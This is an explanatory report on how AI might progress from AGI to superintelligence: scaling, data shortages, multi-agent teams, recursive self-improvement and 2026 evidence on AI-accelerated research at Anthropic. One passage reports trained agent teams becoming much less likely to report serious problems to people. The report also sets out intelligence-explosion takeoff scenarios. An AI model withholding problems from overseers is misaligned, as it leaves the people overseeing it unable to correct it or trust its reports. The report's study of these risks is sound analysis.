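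A more cautious case assumes that investment stops growing. Hardware and algorithms alone would then make a fixed amount of AI work 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times cheaper each year, though the calculation uses a figure of 4.

| Years from now | Effective compute, growing 10 times a year | Cost of work that costs $1 billion today, falling 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times today's | $62.5 million |
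| 4 | 10,000 times | $3.9 million |
| 6 | 1 million times | $244,000 |
| 8 | 100 million times | $15,300 |
| 10 | 10 billion times | $950 |

In the cautious case, a small firm could in eight years afford AI that only a giant company can afford now. That would transform many industries without making any AI system more capable than today's best. Some users might instead have to spend the savings on newer models. A bank, for example, cannot rely on a cheap old model to defend itself against hackers who use an expensive new one.

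The algorithms factor is the hardest to measure. In a 2025 estimate that the report cites, Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI put it at about 6 a year instead of 3. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about a thousand.

Investment is easier to measure, but its growth is harder to sustain. Growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years means spending about 9,500 times as much. A company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year would have to spend about $95 trillion ten years later, which is most of the world's current annual economic output. The ten-billionfold increase is an extrapolation of current trends, and the investment trend almost certainly cannot last that long.

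More computing power does not guarantee more intelligence. One argument for adding it is that thinking is largely a search through possible explanations and plans, so a faster computer can search further. But blind search fails even in chess, where strong programs depend on shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from computing power until someone improves the method.

### Running out of text

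Larger models need more data as well as more computers. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had trained on too little text, and developers have since tried to increase model size and training data together. People do not write fast enough to keep up with this demand. Villalobos and colleagues, cited in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Pictures, sound and video would provide more data, though people may not produce those fast enough either.

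AI can write any amount of new text, but a model that trains repeatedly on its own unselected output may stop improving or get worse. Genewein and colleagues suggest improving the output first:

1. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem, using far more computation than it would for an ordinary user.
2. A checking program, a simulation or another model picks out the best attempts.
3. Developers train the next model on those, so it can produce quickly what the previous one found only after a long search.
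4. The new model moves on to harder problems.

This is much like how AlphaZero learned from its own games. Developers can also collect data from simulated worlds. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data shortage may slow progress without stopping it. Their conclusion is convincing for mathematics and programming, where checking generated data is quick, but less so for fields such as pension policy, where checking is slow. Training on generated data could therefore make AI's abilities even more uneven, with rapid gains in subjects where a computer can check the answers and slow gains elsewhere.

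### Money, power and chips

Spending on AI can keep growing if each generation of systems earns enough to pay for the next, but economists disagree about how large the returns will be. Genewein and colleagues think cost could become a major bottleneck if progress depends on scaling alone. If progress comes mostly from better algorithms, developers could get more from the computers they already have, and cost might matter much less.

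Data centres also need electricity, land, water and rare earths. The largest projects would need power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, which would reduce demand for land and grid power. But rocket exhaust could damage the ozone layer, old hardware would burn up in the atmosphere, and crowded orbits would make collisions more likely.

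Faster chips help less when they have to wait for data. By Amdahl's law, if a chip spends 40% of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, doubling its calculating speed makes the whole job only about 1.4 times faster. Faster connections or a different chip design could reduce the waiting, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the demand for both chips and electricity.

### New methods

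Developers first train today's language models to predict the next piece of text, then adjust them using examples and rewards for solving practice tasks, and finally fix their parameters and release them. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages have begun to use more computing power than the first, so the method has already changed considerably. They distinguish gradual changes like this from a paradigm shift, which would replace the method altogether.

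Present systems have three well-known gaps:

- **Learning after deployment:** if developers keep adjusting a released model's parameters so that it learns from its work, new lessons can overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.
- **Very long tasks:** the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares each piece of text with every other piece, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid this, and other systems look up old material only when they need it.
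- **Robust planning:** models still make poor decisions in situations that change as they act. One possible remedy is a world model, a learned simulation in which a system can try out a plan before carrying it out.

Research in 2026 has made some progress on the first two. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of agents a memory of earlier tasks and found that their scores rose as they worked through a series of tasks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on tasks lasting more than five hours and tested them on research and engineering problems lasting up to twelve. Researchers are also actively working on planning, but Genewein and colleagues still count it among the clear weaknesses of current systems.

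A system that could not learn on the job would hardly count as AGI, so developers may have to close these gaps before they can move on to superintelligence. The second route would then depend on later discoveries, about which much less is known. Candidates include analogue computers, chips that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons, and models that learn by trial and error from the start.

Nobody can forecast a paradigm shift by extending a trend, as forecasters do with hardware prices, because there is no past data to extend. Anyone who could describe the new method in enough detail to predict its effects would already have much of it. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for a new method if existing ones stop improving. A stall on the first route could therefore speed up the second, especially if AI systems short of AGI can help with the search.

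### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun thinks a new paradigm is necessary. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and in later lectures, he argued that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, let alone surpass it.

One of his reasons is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 trillion bytes of data through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned from this visual data how objects fall, roll and break, mostly without being told.

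He also argues that language models drift off course because they write one token at a time. If each token had a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer beyond repair, a 1,000-token answer would avoid this about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never would. LeCun would instead build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions. They would predict only what matters for a plan, such as where a car is going, and ignore details such as how each roadside leaf moves.

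The argument about drift has become less convincing because models can notice and fix many of their mistakes. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This would be practically impossible if small errors could never be repaired.

The argument about the physical world is stronger, but language models may still be a useful starting point, because developers can also train them on images, video and the results of actions. Genewein and colleagues agree that predicting text alone will not lead to AGI, and they include explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers can add what is missing to present systems or have to start again.

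### Many agents working together

The third route is a collective of AGI-level agents. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, and such a collective might do the same on a much larger scale, without any single system becoming much more intelligent than a person.

Under central direction, one agent might split the design of a jet engine into blades, materials, cooling and cost, assign each part to other agents, have a separate group check their results, and change the plan when two parts did not fit together. Human companies need layers of managers because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could exchange messages with every worker, so a very large organisation might need fewer layers.

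A market could coordinate the agents without a chief executive. An agent designing turbine blades might buy a stress calculation from whichever agent offered the best combination of price and quality. Agents that did useful work would earn more and could buy more computing power. The market as a whole might solve problems that no participant fully understood. It could grow out of ordinary trade in AI services without anyone planning a superintelligence.

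### Do more agents perform better?

Most of the recent experiments test small, planned teams rather than markets. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated, some did both, and in others the agents worked independently and a final step simply joined their answers. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so to outperform it, the team had to gain more from dividing the work than it lost by communicating.

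| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another follows the news, but the Minecraft tasks do not. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

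Across all the tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. They tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less left to gain. This casts some doubt on the third route, which begins with agents that are already good at most things. But the 45% threshold comes from tests with fixed, fairly short tasks, and a single AGI might still rarely solve problems that now occupy a whole research field.

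Teams may also do badly because nobody has trained them to work together. Zarov and colleagues trained one 120-billion-parameter model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The agents shared files and a message board, and all received the same reward for the team's result. A time limit gave them a reason to work in parallel.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
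|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Web search | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

The eight-specialist team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests and scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average across all 16. Much of this gain came from extra computation. On the tests where the team did better, a single agent made to write as many tokens as the team closed about four fifths of the gap. But it took about three times as long, so the team's main advantage was speed, which also counts towards superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

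### The cost of coordination

As Zarov and colleagues' teams grew from one specialist to eight, coordination rose from 12% to 30% of working time. The amount of code grew in proportion to N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists would write about 2.3 times as much as one. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so eight would write about 3.9 times as much. Lines of code only roughly measure useful work, and the count of specialists leaves out the chief executive, which may make growth look slower than it was.

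Other experiments found different limits. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), agents debated multiple-choice questions, and accuracy rose as the group grew to four agents, then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents and got the best results from those of intermediate complexity, but extra agents helped only if the underlying model was capable enough.

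Larger groups of agents can do more in total while wasting more effort. When researchers increased the number of agents from 10 to 20 in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks. But the agents had trouble handling requests and submitting finished work in time, and their efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

A better way of dividing the work can greatly raise the limit on team size, so these numbers do not establish a general maximum. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. When the agents split the job into smaller goals, giving one team more computation was better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. When the agents worked in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls.

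*AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for AI research agents, in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time they have:

**P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)**

Here N is the number of agents, t is the time, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the results. If β is 1 and 10 agents score 50 in a given time, the formula gives about 66 for 100 agents, 74 for 1,000 and 79 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The formula also assumes that performance approaches 100 with unlimited agents or time, so it cannot show whether a large enough team could solve every problem.

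Some projects already use far more agents than these controlled experiments. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This suggests that very large groups can do advanced work, but without a comparison group, it is unclear whether 1,000 agents could have done the same.

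### Identical copies and spreading errors

Copies of an AGI share its blind spots, so each extra copy may add little. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. That number keeps rising in some teams as agents join but reaches a hard ceiling in others.

Using different models helps teams of agents perform better. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents while keeping the total number of calls the same. Adding identical agents brought diminishing returns, and smaller teams of varied agents could match 16 identical ones.

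Mistakes can also spread from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work created by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

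Agents can limit some of the damage by checking one another's work. During Zarov and colleagues' training, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But in two of three safety tests, the trained teams became much less likely to report serious problems to people, though they still refused to take part in harmful actions. A collective could therefore get better at catching its members' mistakes while telling outsiders less about what was going wrong.

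### How the routes combine

Progress on one route can help the others. More computing power makes it possible to run more agents, and agents that check one another's work can produce better training data. A new method that halves the computing power each agent needs allows twice as many to run on the same hardware. But the gains do not simply add up, because a computer training a larger model cannot run extra copies of an old one at the same time.

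The routes can also substitute for one another. If individual systems stopped improving near the human level, companies could still run more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn 10,000 into more than six million in two years. The experiments suggest that output would rise much more slowly than the number of workers, especially on tasks with a fixed solution or steps that must be done in order.

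Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of AGI would be a single event that changes everything, because several kinds of progress might continue at once. If AI progress keeps accelerating, they think a series of large changes across science and technology is more likely. Mathematics, for example, might change years before medicine does. Their definition of superintelligence as a clear step above AGI describes the size of the gap, not how suddenly AI would cross it.

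## How quickly could AI that improves AI close the gap?

Recursive self-improvement is the route from AGI to ASI that could make takeoff very short. The supply of new chips grows only as fast as factories and investors allow, but when AI does some of the research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

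### Designs, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues compare the ways AI could improve itself with the ways humans became more capable, through genes, culture and cooperation.

An AI system's code and the plans for its hardware correspond to genes. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose programs and automatic tests pick out the best. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly, and has improved chip circuits. With savings like these, a developer can train a stronger model for the same money, and that model can propose better programs. Human genes change over many generations, but an AI agent can rewrite code in an afternoon, so better designs may matter much more for AI than genetic change did in recent human history.

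Culture corresponds to data that saves someone from thinking the same thing through again, such as a proof, a software tool or a note about a failed experiment. Other agents can look it up, or developers can train the next model on it. This kind of improvement works even if nobody changes the system's design, just as people learned to build aircraft although their brains were much the same as their ancestors'. Genewein and colleagues think it may already be happening in models that reason at length before they answer.

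Specialists can also free up resources for the whole group. Suppose one agent learns to spot experiments that will fail, saving a laboratory a tenth of its computing time. The laboratory could use that time to run more agents, some of which may find further savings. The team experiments described earlier did not test this, because they gave each team a fixed budget. Most of today's specialist agents are copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain more from working in parallel than from real expertise.

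People still direct all these processes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which would need no direction. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The machine would need complete knowledge of itself, and it would miss real improvements that it could not prove. In practice, developers try a change and test the result, so self-improvement can go only as fast as they can produce trustworthy tests.

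### When does each round get faster?

Many estimates of takeoff speed depend on *r*, which is how many times software ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software ability here means roughly how much research AI can do on a fixed set of computers.

Suppose AI does all the research and has completed one unit of it. Doubling the total requires one more unit, the next doubling requires two, and the one after that four. The work doubles each time, but the AI also becomes 2^*r* times as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^*r*, or 2^(1−*r*), times as long as the one before.

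The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that the number of computers never grows.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings of effort | Improvement in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years | 128 times |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 4,096 times |

When *r* is 0.7, the research gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it, so progress continues but slows down. When *r* is 1.2, the second ten doublings take only about 17 months. The doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. A small change in *r* changes this total considerably. If *r* were 1.5, it would be 41 months.

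Growth that would reach infinity by a fixed date is called hyperbolic, and no real system can sustain it until that date. In the example, the 44th doubling would take less than a day, and by then the software would be more than a quadrillion times better than at the start. Researchers could not run useful experiments that fast, and long before then they would probably run out of ways to make the software more efficient. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape, but they say nobody knows at what level it would flatten. It could be just above human level or far beyond Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence.

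### Estimates of *r*

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how to estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One measure of efficiency is the computing power needed to train a model as good as the 2019 language model GPT-2, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

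Effort is harder to measure because it includes people, experiments and AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of two to three each year, and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3. If total effort triples each year, the efficiency estimates they collect imply the following values.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
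|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, another estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, so the available data do not show whether the process would speed up or slow down. The values may also be too high if AI does the research on a fixed set of computers, because some past efficiency gains depended on increasing computing power.

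Other estimates are just as uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *r* and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues studied several kinds of ordinary software. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, their results leave hyperbolic growth possible but do not prove it.

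### Ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays above 1

Bloom and colleagues found that Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but this still suggests that *r* is above 1 for computer chips. Over some four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings in chip density.

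Progress in chips did not explode, because denser chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers; companies had to hire and train them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study, among others, as finding that past improvements in AI algorithms similarly did not make later ones so much easier that progress could accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. Acceleration would need a further feedback loop, in which better algorithms also supply more or better researchers.

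Automated research would provide that loop. By the earlier calculation, the owner of a digital researcher could multiply it 18-fold within about two years at the same cost, whereas the chip industry took decades to do the same. This is a good reply to the claim that growing difficulty must stop progress, but it doesn't show that the supply of AI researchers will always grow faster than the difficulty, which is what an *r* above 1 would mean.

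Easy gains run out in AI research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

### The other links in the loop

The simple model assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply *r* by two numbers, which measure how strongly better algorithms raise a model's ability and how strongly greater ability raises research effort. Suppose *r* is 1.2, but a 10% gain in efficiency adds only about 6% to research effort. The strength of the whole loop is then 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is below 1, so progress slows even though *r* is above 1.

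If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call **self-sustaining acceleration**. To estimate how close AI is to that point, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9%, based on how much AI engineers report that AI helps them.

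The gap between the two figures is larger than it looks, because the gains compound. At 9% a point, a model that scores ten points higher makes research about 2.4 times as productive; at 15%, about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own. They see signs that the 9% figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a change soon.

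Even a loop that passes the test may do so only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55, a speed-up of about 1.8. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total to 50, a speed-up of 2. Growth would therefore speed up only temporarily unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

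### A superhuman AI researcher might still be a poor doctor

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI that improves AI could get better very quickly at tasks whose answers are quick and easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, while improving at its old pace in medicine and law, where checking takes far longer.

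An ASI has to surpass people in virtually all fields, so an intelligence explosion confined to tasks that can be checked quickly would produce an extraordinary machine but not an ASI. The machine's designers might then use it to find better ways of learning from scarce medical data, but the growth model does not guarantee this extra step, and it could lengthen takeoff.

Money creates slower loops that do reach the wider economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data for the next model. Davidson and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of such connected loops, which Cunningham and colleagues apply. Several loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. If the research loop had a strength of 0.7, and the loops through training and research spending added 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.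 But it would accelerate only as fast as companies can earn money and build data centres, so takeoff would probably take years.

### Could a shortage of computers stop an explosion?

AI systems that do AI research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training.

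Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers. Researchers might learn more from each experiment, run smaller ones, or work out the answer on paper. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution (σ). The higher σ is, the more a laboratory can replace computers with researchers, or the reverse. When σ is low, extra researchers are of little use without more computers, just as extra drivers are of little use without more cars.

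In a standard economic formula, the result depends heavily on σ. Suppose researchers and computers start out equally important, and a laboratory gets 1,000 times as many AI researchers but no more computers for experiments.

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

In the first case, output can never more than double, no matter how many researchers the laboratory adds. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion through software alone is possible only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started one without AI. When σ is above 1, the conditions for an explosion are much easier to meet.

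They tried to estimate σ from past spending by leading AI companies, using changes in the relative cost of staff and computers. One calculation suggested that researchers can readily replace computers. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they cannot. Past data may also be a poor guide to how well AI researchers could replace computers if they were far better than people at choosing experiments.

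Human labour can become a bottleneck too. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most tenfold if people must still do 10% of it at their old pace, and at most 20-fold if they must do 5%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that an explosion needs both an ever larger AI workforce and an ever smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. The slower of these two changes determines the pace.

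The amount of work that can happen at once is also limited. Ten thousand agents may try the same promising idea, or wait for one result before they can choose the next experiment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell, which concludes that such constraints could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

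In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion bear a heavy burden of proof, because they predict growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. Very few processes in nature or the economy have sustained anything like that. He gives several reasons to expect the acceleration to fail: ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and resources such as energy run short.

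He also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, but performance in chess and some other fields rose by only about the same amount each year. If each equal step in intelligence requires a doubling of computing power, exponential growth in hardware gives only steady progress.

This last point depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves steadily in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Intelligence has no natural unit, so neither scale is the true one.

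Thorstad's argument is strongest against the idea that growth could remain hyperbolic for a long time, which Genewein and colleagues, citing him, call a strong assumption. But superintelligence might not require growth to last long. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, ten doublings of effort improve the software about 4,000-fold. If that were enough to get from AGI to ASI, the process could slow down afterwards without affecting the takeoff. Neither Thorstad nor defenders of an explosion can show whether the obstacles would arrive before ASI without knowing how far apart AGI and ASI are.

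### How long might the gap last?

Takeoff forecasts combine how much progress separates AGI from ASI with how fast AI can make that progress. The amount of progress is often expressed as the number of years it would have taken at the pace before AI began to help.

| Progress needed, at the old pace | Twice the old pace | Twice the old pace at first, then doubling every year | Ten times the old pace |
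|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 40 years | 20 years | 4.3 years | 4 years |

A gap four times as wide takes four times as long to cross if the pace of progress is constant, but less than twice as long if the pace keeps doubling. People who expect acceleration to continue therefore tend to forecast a short transition from AGI to ASI, even when they think ASI would be far more capable.

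Assuming that AI had fully automated AI research, Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and only a roughly 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes faster progress. In it, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI first outperforms the best human programmers, a milestone that AI could reach before it was general enough to count as AGI.

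Most AI researchers expected a slower change when last surveyed. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of "high-level machine intelligence". The median answer was 20%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that answers to such questions had changed little over the years. In a 2022 round of the survey, the median estimate was a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of the same milestone.

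These answers are more cautious than they first appear because of their starting point. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder to achieve than AGI and already resembles some definitions of ASI. The researchers were estimating how long it would take to go from better than every worker to vastly better, and many still doubted it would happen within two years. They also answered before AI systems did much AI research.

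### How much faster was Anthropic in 2026?

By 2026, AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research, so forecasters could draw on that experience as well as on comparisons with chips and other software. Anthropic reported in September that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages.

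If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with tasks it does not lead, so the actual speedup could be higher. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Research does not necessarily grow as much as code, because researchers also have to choose questions and interpret results. In a simple formula that gives code half the weight and holds everything else constant, research would increase by a factor of the square root of eight,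 or about 2.8.

Kwa found every standard model he tried gave a figure above two. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may be wrong, since AI can easily produce long programs. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Kwa noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

The most detailed evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The researchers studied test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised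 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, but METR stressed that the 80% figure was uncertain.

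### How good is the evidence of a doubling?

The index consists of tasks that testers can check easily, which are the easiest tasks for AI companies to train their models to do. Progress in other kinds of work may have been slower. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

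The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer models make that explanation much harder to defend.

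Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers a rival explanation for at least some of the earlier acceleration. AI progress sped up on three of its four measures, and the explanation that fit best was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can therefore speed up progress even if AI didn't do the research behind it. METR agreed that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but thought AI assistance explained most of the acceleration by October 2026.

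Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may then wait a week for a training run.

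Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

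METR's researchers also compared the August risk report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. One of its indicators implied 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" therefore accurately reported the central estimate but hid how close it was to two. METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

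### From assistant to independent researcher

So far, AI has sped up research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that generate their own training data, revise their own programs or automate experiments. Some of these systems keep useful changes, and a few also get better at finding the next change, though only in limited settings. Wen concludes that the studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

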